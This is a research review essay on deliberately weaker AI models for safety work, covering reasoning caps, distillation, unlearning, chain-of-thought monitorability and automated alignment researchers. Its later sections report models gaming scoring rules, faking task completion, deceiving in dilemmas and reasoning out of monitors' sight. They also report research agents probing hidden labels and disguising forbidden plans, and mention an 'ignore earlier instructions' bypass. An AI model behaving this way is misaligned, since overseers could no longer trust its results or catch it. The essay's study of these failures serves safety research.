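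The loss of long reasoning depends largely on how often the cap cuts off a rollout. The base model ran past 8k tokens on 24% of the easy problems, 79% of the standard ones and 99% of the hard ones. The Skywork results fit this pattern. The cap in that work cut off about 40% of rollouts at first, and training shortened the average answer from 12,500 tokens to 5,400 without lowering accuracy at a 32k budget, though Skywork's model was different and may have had more left to gain from reinforcement learning.

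Zero scores for unfinished rollouts explain only part of the loss. When training ignored those rollouts, so that long reasoning carried no penalty, the model still lost 19 points at 64k tokens. Only rollouts that fitted within the cap could earn a reward, which was apparently enough to shift the model towards short reasoning. The biggest loss came from imitation training, which used no penalties. For this, Zavidnyi and colleagues cut the model's own long solutions off at 4k tokens, made it answer, kept the examples with correct answers and trained the model to copy them.

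Training the model to copy naturally short solutions did no such damage, and Zavidnyi and colleagues concluded that the harm comes from examples whose reasoning stops artificially. They may be right, but the naturally short solutions barely changed the model's scores at any budget, so the model may have learned very little from them.

The different versions also give a developer several levels to choose from. At 64k tokens, the base model scored 78.8%, and the trained versions ranged from 40% to 83%, including scores of about 50%, 57%, 60%, 70% and 72%. Each level takes a separate training run. Most of these scores come from one run each, with a margin of error of around 9 or 10 points, so nobody could reliably aim for a particular score with this method yet.

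### Whether a trained limit is harder to remove

A token budget imposed from outside stops working as soon as somebody raises it. After training with a capped budget, raising the budget does little by itself, so anyone who wanted the full capability back would have to make the model think longer. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried this with the Qwen model trained at a 4k-token cap, deleting its answer and adding "Wait" up to four times. With a 64k-token budget, this added nothing on AIME, 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They concluded that training had compressed the model's reasoning, not just taught it to stop early.

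This was a weak test, because it added only about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens. That would have brought the model's AIME answers to an average of about 8,000 tokens, while the base model averaged 27,300 and scored under 8% with a budget of 8k. The experiment doesn't show what the trained model could do with another 20,000 tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a stricter version of budget forcing, which repeats "Wait" until the reasoning reaches an exact length. That would test the limit better, although the model might just repeat itself.

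Changing the prompt can also loosen the limit. In a separate experiment, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen with a sentence in its prompt that stated the 4k budget. The trained model used 2,500 tokens on average and scored 38.3% on AIME with that sentence, compared with 5,600 tokens and 52.2% without it. The base model scored 76.1%, so a user who deleted the sentence could recover about 14 of the 38 points lost.

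Zavidnyi and colleagues also measured how often at least one of three attempts at a problem was right, but three attempts are too few to show how far repeated sampling would overcome the limit. They didn't retrain the models with a higher cap. The Skywork experiment comes closest to such a test. One run started with an 8k cap and switched to 16k after 540 steps. Answer length and accuracy began to rise immediately, and within about 500 more steps the model had caught up with one trained at 16k throughout, at about 60% on the 2024 AIME. Developers now routinely start with a low cap and raise it later to save compute. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes how the cap for another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, was raised from 8k to 16k and then to 24k.

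Retraining requires the weights, so the limit should hold better against a customer than against the company that made the model or a thief who stole it. The limit might not appear in the strongest models at all, since Zavidnyi and colleagues tested only models with at most about five billion active parameters. They also suggest that training a model to follow different effort settings may weaken the effect, because the model learns to treat its budget as variable. The mixed-budget round in Wen and colleagues' training fits that idea.

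### The cost of a trained limit

Capped training improves a model's performance within its budget but limits it beyond that budget. Part of the improvement comes simply from the model finishing within the budget. Budget forcing raised the base Qwen's score on AIME from 0.6% to 9.4% at about 4k tokens. On GPQA, it raised the score from 4% to 60%, close to the 4k-trained model's 67%. But the trained model scored 35.9% on AIME at 4k, far more than the base model did with forcing, so it had also learned to solve hard problems in fewer tokens.

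For a developer who wants less capable AI, this is a drawback. The trained Qwen's AIME answers are about a fifth as long as before, so a company could produce roughly five times as many with the same number of tokens. The trained model would also be more capable than the original under a tight budget imposed from outside. Shorter reasoning also gives people less text to check. The model may be doing more of its thinking inside the network, which would be the opaque reasoning that Greenblatt and Stastny most want to avoid, but Zavidnyi and colleagues didn't measure this.

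Of the versions tested, training the model to imitate cut-off solutions comes closest to limiting it without also making it more efficient. It produced the lowest score at 64k, 40.4%, and a fairly small gain at 8k, from 9.2% to 18.5%. An engineer who wanted an efficient model would reject it, but it might suit a developer who wanted a weaker one, if the limit also held after retraining and when the model was forced to reason for longer.

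## Distilled and smaller models as intermediate capability levels

Another way to build in lower capability is to use a model with fewer weights. A small model has less room for knowledge and does less computation per token, and users can't change that by editing the prompt. Distillation is the usual way to make a small model as capable as possible. Developers can vary several parts of the process, including the student's size, the amount of training and the choice of teacher.

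### Learning from probabilities and from written reasoning

In classic distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose a training text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. In ordinary training, the student learns only that the next word was "Canberra". A teacher might give 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney and almost nothing to "banana", so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible. Training minimises

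−Σ p_T(a) log p_S(a),

where p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

To distil written reasoning, a developer has the teacher solve many problems, usually discards the solutions with wrong answers, and trains the student to reproduce the rest token by token. This requires only the teacher's text, so a company can do it with a rival's model. But the text includes only the tokens the teacher chose, without the probabilities it gave the alternatives. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a small student trained on the teacher's full probabilities was about as confident as its accuracy justified, while one trained only on the teacher's most likely token was overconfident.

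A student that only copies good solutions also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher grade it. In the version that Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, the reward for each token is log p_T − log p_S, so training favours tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does.

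### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the actual next token) on new text:

L_S(N_S, D_S, L_T) = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(L̃_S d₁))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α′ + B/D_S^β′)^γ′

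| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_S | the student's loss |
| L_T | the teacher's loss |
| N_S | the student's parameters, leaving out those that only convert tokens into numbers |
| D_S | the number of tokens used to distil the student |
| L̃_S | the loss the student would reach with the same size and data but no teacher |
| d₁ | the ratio of L_T to L̃_S around which the teacher's influence changes |
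| c₀, c₁, f₁ | fitted constants for the teacher's influence |
| A, B, α′, β′, γ′ | fitted constants for the student's size and data |

For example, a teacher with a loss of 2.2 might be distilled into a student with 1 billion parameters, using 20 billion tokens. A separate formula for ordinary training gives L̃_S = 2.37. With the fitted constants, the three factors after the plus sign are 0.134, 0.387 and 2.26. Their product is 0.117, and adding it to the teacher's loss gives a student loss of about 2.32.

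Now suppose the developer wants a loss of 2.27. Doubling the student's size would achieve this, and so would using nearly three times the data:

| Student's parameters | Distillation tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 billion | 2.39 |
| 0.7 billion | 20 billion | 2.35 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.32 |
| 1 billion | 55 billion | 2.27 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.25 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 2.27 |

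The steps can be as small as the developer likes. Making the 1-billion-parameter student 10% bigger lowers its loss by only about 0.008. But the formula's predictions can be off by up to about 1%, or 0.02, which is as much as the loss would change if the student's size changed by 30%. A developer who wanted more precision than that would have to train several students and measure their losses.

Busbridge and colleagues saw some students beat their teachers, although the formula always predicts a higher loss for the student than for its teacher. A developer therefore can't treat the teacher's level as a ceiling for the student.

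### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A better teacher lowers the first term of the formula, L_T, but raises the factor 1/L_T^c₀, because a student falls further short of a teacher that is harder to imitate. Past some point, the second effect outweighs the first and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. For the 1-billion-parameter student above, lowering the teacher's loss from 2.2 to 1.7 lowers the student's from 2.32 to 2.25, but a teacher at 1.6 brings it back up to 2.26. These teachers would be better than any in the experiments, so the exact turning point is an extrapolation, but Busbridge and colleagues observed the effect directly in other teacher-student pairs.

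Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, found that the best teacher was about 2.5 times the student's size. However, they made each student by cutting down its own teacher, so a larger teacher also meant removing more of the network. Busbridge and colleagues think size is only part of the explanation. Their formula depends on how well the teacher predicts text compared with how well the student could learn to.

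The effect is real but modest in recent work. Bao and colleagues distilled mathematical skill into a 0.5-billion-parameter student, which reached 40.8% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student also did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion one, until the researchers gave less weight to the teacher's unreliable guidance. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student gained about as much from a 4-billion-parameter teacher as from a 14-billion one. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that when students learn from written reasoning, the effect appears on only some tasks. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training the student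 for longer can also change which teacher is best.

A developer whose newest model is far more capable than intended may therefore get a slightly better small student by distilling from an older, weaker model than from the newest one. Losing a few points by distilling from the newest one isn't a serious problem, though, since the aim is a less capable model anyway.

### From loss to research ability

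Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with research. Suppose that one token in 10,000 determines which experiment to run, and that a student gives the right choice a probability of 5% where its teacher gave 50%. The student would be far worse at research, but this difference would raise its loss by only 0.00023, about a hundredth of the formula's error. Two students with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in research ability.

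Bao and colleagues predicted accuracy directly instead. They trained teachers and students from the Qwen2.5 family, in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the best accuracy G that each student reached:

1 − G = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (1 − G_T)^0.95

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's sizes in billions of parameters, and G_T is the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the values for a teacher of the student's size. Doubling the student's size while keeping the same smaller teacher cuts the student's error rate by about 19%, for example from 20% to 16%. When Bao and colleagues left the largest students or teachers out of the fit, the formula predicted the results for those models to within about one percentage point.

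This is encouraging, but it worked for mathematics problems that had known answers and resembled the training problems. Alignment research has no known answers to check against, so nobody could fit such a formula for it yet.

### How finely model families are spaced

The Qwen2.5 experiments also show that the steps between students can be small. Depending on the teacher, the 7-billion-parameter student scored between 72.7% and 81.9%, and the 14-billion-parameter student between 77.7% and 87.3%. With five teachers for each size, the scores within a size are a little over 2 points apart on average, and the two ranges overlap. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra's score rises 9 points from low to medium effort, though on a different test.

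A developer can get still finer steps by stopping training early. At first, accuracy in each run rose almost in a straight line with the student's distance from its starting point, measured by the square root of the difference between its old and new token probabilities. Individual checkpoints were typically within 0.3 to 1.3 points of that line. Later, progress became irregular, and some students got worse.

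The model families that companies release have wider gaps between sizes. In tests by Li and colleagues, R1-32B scored about twice as high as R1-7B on the 2024 AIME, and gpt-oss comes in only two sizes. Extra training can close a gap between sizes. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that learned by consulting a stronger one and then scored 30.3 on software tasks, against 30.6 for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token. Size alone therefore doesn't determine a model's capability, and a developer has to test each student again after further training.

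Pruning makes a smaller model by cutting parts out of a trained one, such as neurons or whole layers. This damages the model, but distillation from the original repairs some of the damage. Zhang and colleagues used this method to cut Meta's LLaMA2 from 7 billion parameters to 3 billion, training the smaller model, called MiniMA, on 126 billion tokens. MiniMA solved 11% of the problems on the coding benchmark HumanEval, while a model made by another method, which removed layers without retraining, solved none. With pruning, a developer can choose how much to cut and doesn't have to train each intermediate size from scratch.

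Nested models hold several sizes in one set of weights. The developer trains the full network and also trains part of it, such as half of the neurons in each layer, to work alone. Google's Gemma 3n, from 2025, contains a model with an effective size of 2 billion parameters inside one with 4 billion, and developers can extract sizes in between. Switching sizes is almost as quick as changing a token budget. But anyone who has the full set of weights also has the largest model, so the smaller size limits only people who receive just the extracted part or use the model through the company's servers.

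### Which abilities a student loses

Smaller students aren't evenly weaker. MiniMA lost almost nothing on one test and nearly half its score on another:

| Test | LLaMA2, 7 billion | MiniMA, 3 billion | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 32.0 | 31.6 | 99% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 11.0 | 86% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.6 | 22.5 | 71% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 46.0 | 28.5 | 62% |
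| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.1 | 8.1 | 58% |

Guessing gets 25% on MMLU's four-choice questions, so MiniMA kept only about 3.5 of the original model's 21 points above chance, a greater loss than the raw scores suggest. Averaging the five tests would have hidden most of this loss. These models are old and weak, and a modern student might lose different abilities.

In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers routinely miss such losses because they report only a main score. A student can match its teacher on that score and still be worse at estimating when it might be wrong, checking its own work, recovering from errors or handling rare cases. Wang cites tests of distilled programming models whose performance fell up to 285% further than their teachers' on deliberately altered inputs.

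If this pattern holds for stronger models, it complicates things for a developer who wants a less capable model for safety research. The abilities on Wang's list make research trustworthy, and low effort settings seem to reduce some of them too. A student model could keep enough programming skill to be dangerous but lose the habit of checking its conclusions. The developer would have to test for these losses separately and train the missing skills back in.

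### The order problem

A more basic limitation of distillation from a stronger model is that somebody must train the stronger model first. A developer whose newest model is more capable than intended can distil it into a weaker one and deploy only that, but the stronger model still exists. Someone could steal its weights, or managers could decide to use it after all. If it is misaligned, it may already have caused harm during its own training or testing.

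The developer must also run the strong model at length to write or grade the student's training data, even if nobody trusts that model. Deleting the strong model afterwards would remove the risk of theft, but few companies would want to lose their best model.

Training a strong model just to distil it doesn't save compute either. When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute used to train the teacher, the best distilled student always did worse than a model of the same size trained directly with the same total compute. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as training a whole family of students.

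A developer can avoid the order problem by training small models first. Suppose each training run uses three times the compute of the one before. All the earlier runs together use at most half as much compute as the last one (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2). The developer tests each model and stops at the first that can do the job, which limits the overshoot to what a threefold increase in compute can add. If that is still too much, the developer can distil this last model into one whose capability falls between it and its predecessor, and the strongest model created is still only slightly above the target. This approach takes time because every model must be fully trained before its test results mean much.

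Small models can also teach larger ones. Whenever Bao and colleagues used a teacher smaller than the student, the student became more accurate than its teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, although no 0.5-billion-parameter student exceeded 40.8%. A company could use this method to train a more capable model without first creating a stronger one to teach it. But the large student already had abilities from earlier training, so using a weak teacher does not guarantee that the student will be weak.

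### Whether students inherit unwanted traits

A developer who distils an untrusted model wants to copy its skills but not its aims. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that filtering the training data may not be enough to keep the aims out. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a second copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the teacher's animal much more often than it had before the training.

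Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting weights. If two models start out identical, a training step that brings the student's outputs on any text closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. They found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. This would make the transfer less of a concern when distilling into a smaller model, which can't have the same starting weights as its teacher.

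Replies in 2026 disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a kind of training that saves compute by leaving the model's weights alone and training a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when its prompt began with the same standard text as in training, and in 13% without that text, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen, two model families.

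Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found transfer in both of these situations. It occurred in small models when they trained all the weights, and between models with different starting weights, sizes and designs. But with number lists, it was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase was 35 percentage points. Between models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, only 18% did, and the typical increase was 2 points.

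Training on the teacher's probabilities transferred more of its preferences. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though Tang and colleagues had removed mentions of bears from the text. Much of this transfer probably wasn't very subliminal, because the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities and the student could copy those directly. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training signal, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million one. A developer can use the same fix for any trait that shows up in a short list of words, but can't use it for scheming, which doesn't show up that way.

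Distillation can also transfer skill while passing on less of an unwanted trait. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, distilled mathematical skill from strong teachers that had hidden animal preferences. Two changes kept the gains in mathematics and greatly reduced the unwanted preference. One was to train on a smaller set of examples, repeated more often. The other was inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompts so that the student doesn't learn to show it unasked.

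An animal preference is a very simple stand-in for misalignment, and a teacher's more complex aims might transfer more or less easily. The evidence so far suggests that a student of a different size, trained on filtered text, inherits few such traits, and that training on the teacher's probabilities is riskier than training on its text. A developer who doesn't trust the teacher might therefore accept a somewhat worse student.

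### Whether removed abilities stay removed

If a model has overshot mainly in hacking, its developer might prefer to remove only that skill. Unlearning methods try to do this by training a finished model to perform badly on a chosen subject. They usually only hide the ability, and brief further training on the subject brings it back.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues found that distilling a model after unlearning makes the removed capability harder to restore. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used unlearning to suppress its Korean. They distilled the result into a randomly initialized network of the same size. They then tried to restore each model's Korean with up to 500 steps of training at several learning rates, and counted the most successful attempt. The model that had only undergone unlearning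 recovered its Korean quickly. The distilled model recovered much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean learned it. They got similar results with multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to copy a model that had never seen Korean, until the two gave almost identical outputs. The retrained model still relearned Korean quickly, but a network that started from random weights and was trained on the same outputs did not. This matters for any attempt to limit capability, because it shows that a model can behave almost exactly as if it lacked an ability and still have most of it in its weights.

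Distilling into a completely new network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They mixed its weights with random noise,

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise,

and then distilled the undamaged model into it. A larger α made relearning harder but the repair more expensive, while β, which sets the strength of the noise, mattered less. At its strongest, this resisted relearning as well as retraining on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute. On a more realistic test with knowledge relevant to biological weapons and hacking, it also slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by about 5%.

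Later work supports the idea that abilities a model never learned are harder to restore than abilities it has learned to hide. In *DUET* (2026), a model prompted to avoid a subject discussed it when a user told it to ignore earlier instructions, but a student distilled from that model didn't. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared unlearning with removing medical text from the training data. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times fewer tokens to undo the unlearning than to undo the filtering, and the gap grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject throughout the first stage of training, which more than doubled resistance to relearning compared with filtering alone. Lee and colleagues' students did, at best, about as well as filtered models, so suppression from the start may work better than distillation when the developer knows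 in advance what to leave out.

The protection depends on the student starting from random or nearly random weights. Developers usually distil reasoning into a student that has already trained on a vast amount of text, as Bao and colleagues did, and whatever it learned earlier stays in its weights. All these experiments used small models. An attacker with enough data and compute can also teach a model almost anything again.

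The idea of using distillation to limit what an AI knows is older than large language models. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for minimum description length), Drexler (2015) imagined that AI systems could improve themselves before anyone knew how to make them safe. He proposed having such a system produce the most compact AI that could still learn well. Vocabulary, history and plans about the outside world take up space and aren't needed for learning in general, so they would tend to drop out. People would then teach each copy of this learner only what its job required, and could reset it after a task so that it didn't accumulate knowledge.

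Drexler wanted to keep the ability to learn and strip out knowledge, whereas developers today mostly want a student model to keep its teacher's knowledge and skills. His proposal also has the order problem, because the dangerous system must exist before anyone can distil it. Drexler admitted it could be extremely hard to judge what a very intelligent learner would work out from the little it had learned. This would be especially hard in alignment research, where the AI would need to know a good deal about people, computers and other AIs to be of any use.

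## Restraining a strong model or giving a weak model more time

A developer can often reach the same score by giving a strong model a small token budget or a weaker model, such as a distilled student, a large one. Although the two systems score the same, they may not be equally safe. The strong model does more of its thinking inside the network, where nobody can read it, while the weak one has to write more of its thinking down. The weak one probably also makes more mistakes, which somebody has to find.

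### How much people can read

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the two options directly, using a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of 100. OpenAI gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at many levels of reasoning effort. It compared models with the same average score on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and programming contest problems from Codeforces. In general, a smaller model at higher effort could come close to the score of a large model at low effort, and it was easier to monitor.

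Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these results, explain how they measured this. A second model, the monitor, reads the first model's output and predicts some fact about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task that has no honest solution. In its basic form, the measure is

monitorability = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases left alone).

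A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest runs it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of the honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Across 13 evaluations, monitorability tended to rise with the length of the chain of thought. It was generally quite low when the monitor had only short reasoning, or only actions and answers. A tight token budget on a strong model therefore removes much of the text that would have made the model easy to supervise.

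The smaller model needs more inference compute and may score slightly lower. OpenAI calls this extra compute and possible loss in score a monitorability tax. The comparison is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so two models with equal scores might not perform equally well on unfamiliar work.

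Weaker models aren't always easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tested small open models and found only a weak link between ability and monitorability. It reports that for Qwen3-4B, better mathematical ability was associated with lower monitorability, while better coding ability was associated with higher monitorability.

When a small reasoning budget leaves a monitor with little to read, a developer can recover some of the missing information by asking the model about its work afterwards. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had done anything sketchy, and gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote before replying. This helped most at low reasoning effort. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less, because the models admitted more in their reasoning than in their answers. But some misbehaviour takes hardly any reasoning. When Guan and colleagues gave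 models tasks with broken tools, a model only had to lie that it had finished, and the monitor missed many of these lies.

### Reasoning without any text

A token budget limits only written reasoning, not the opaque reasoning that Greenblatt and Stastny worry about in their Redwood Research essay. With a budget of zero, a strong model still does its full computation for each token of its answer.

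In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many co-authors measured how long a task models can complete without reasoning in writing. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. These covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and skills that matter for safety, such as reasoning about how to scheme. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing out their reasoning before they answered.

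The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the average time a person would need with paper, pencil and a calculator but no AI. Some benchmarks included these times, and the researchers ran small trials with people for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples. The second measure was the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, used to solve the question in eight tries. The researchers dropped the questions that o3-mini never solved.

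For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of difficulty and found the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 with no written reasoning, this was the level of questions that take a human about three minutes or o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. The same token budget therefore gives different models different levels of capability.

The horizon without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues note that horizons for software tasks with written reasoning have doubled about twice as fast. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning. If the slower trend continues, the horizon without written reasoning will reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

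Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for a model to plan a long-term bid for power or decide to collude with its copies.

Their figure is meant as a lower bound on what a model could hide. Reasoning models don't normally answer immediately and might do better with other prompts. A model might also learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text, which the tests don't count. But some questions mainly test memory, so the models may be doing less reasoning than the human times suggest. The study measures only what models can do silently and doesn't show that they are hiding anything.

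A developer also gains little by going back one release. If the yearly doubling holds, a leading model from six months earlier would have a horizon of about 2.1 minutes instead of three. A small distilled model might have a much shorter horizon, but Ward and colleagues tested only frontier models. A model must be much weaker to reduce opaque reasoning substantially, and it then needs much more time to reach the same score.

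### Misbehaviour at different reasoning lengths

Longer reasoning might also change what a model chooses to do. A model could use the extra tokens to find a dishonest shortcut or to notice that the shortcut is dishonest, and researchers have found evidence of both.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tests to study how often models exploit a scoring rule in ways their users don't want. In one, the file for one of several tasks is empty, but the model can pass a loose automatic check by making up an answer. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

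All six models with adjustable effort exploited the rules more often at high effort than at low. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high meant 16,000. But the effect was weak, and for three of the six models the error bars overlapped. Every model also cheated less with more effort on at least one test. On the sales test, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. With reasoning switched off, the two Claude models cheated at least as often as at any other setting, so the smallest budget isn't necessarily the safest.

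Training had a clearer effect on cheating than reasoning effort did. In four pairs of open models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated 32% to 170% more often than the version it was trained from. Lowering a model's reasoning budget doesn't undo that training.

Moral dilemmas gave the opposite result. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option, such as whether to correct a manager who praises them for a colleague's analysis. Honesty had a stated downside, such as losing a raise. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and more often when they could reason first. They generally became more honest the longer they reasoned, up to 64 sentences.

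Yuan and colleagues suspect that the arguments in the reasoning are only part of the explanation. Deceptive answers were fragile, and the models often switched to the honest option when the researchers reworded the question, sampled a new answer or added noise inside the network. Writing many sentences of reasoning may have a similar effect. If so, longer reasoning wouldn't help with a model whose deception is stable, as a schemer's might be. The models were also recommending an action in a story, which is very different from deceiving their own developers.

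To test whether the reasoning revealed the choice, Yuan and colleagues cut each text off before the model stated its decision and had Gemini 3 Flash predict it. Gemini identified about 97% of the texts that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception. The researchers describe the second figure as no better than chance, which is a little harsh, because a monitor that catches 53% of deceptive cases and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones scores 0.51 on OpenAI's measure, about twice the score of random guessing. Still, Gemini missed almost half of the deceptive cases after reading nearly 1,000 words of reasoning, so a long chain of thought doesn't guarantee that people can tell what a model is about to do.

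There is even less evidence on whether models notice that they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, and they didn't break the result down by effort. Most of the companies also show only summaries of their models' reasoning, or none of it. A model with a smaller budget might notice tests less often, or it might just stop writing down that it has noticed one.

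### Automated alignment researchers

A weaker model may be easier to watch, but a developer who wants it to do safety research also needs it to be capable enough for the work. In 2026, two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme gave AI agents days to work on alignment problems and compared the agents with people.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. The researchers measured progress by the performance gap recovered:

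(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

where the best possible score is what the same student achieves when it trains on correct answers. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared its findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a score.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

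The 97% came from a test that the agents could query as often as they liked, so they could fit their methods to it. On new kinds of tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and made performance in coding worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, which could have been noise, though they tested only one simple version of the method.

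The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked instead of training a model to judge them, as they were supposed to. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score changed.

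Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to stop this by limiting how often the agents could submit. Only very strict limits worked, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still found the same tricks.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten known problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods for small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method got about 30 minutes on one chip. Methods were scored by the share of the possible improvement they achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's honest answers from 60% to 80% would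 achieve half of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception, 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. Results for all ten problems also improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. However, all ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, by about 10 to 12 points on five of the problems. The agents' rules disqualified a method only if it clearly harmed the model's abilities, and the tests were too small to show clear harm from drops of this size.

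Twenty-eight people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and submitted only about four per problem, while the agents had about 150 attempts. The researchers also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

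A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to get a better score by chance. Some agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but the researchers point out that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

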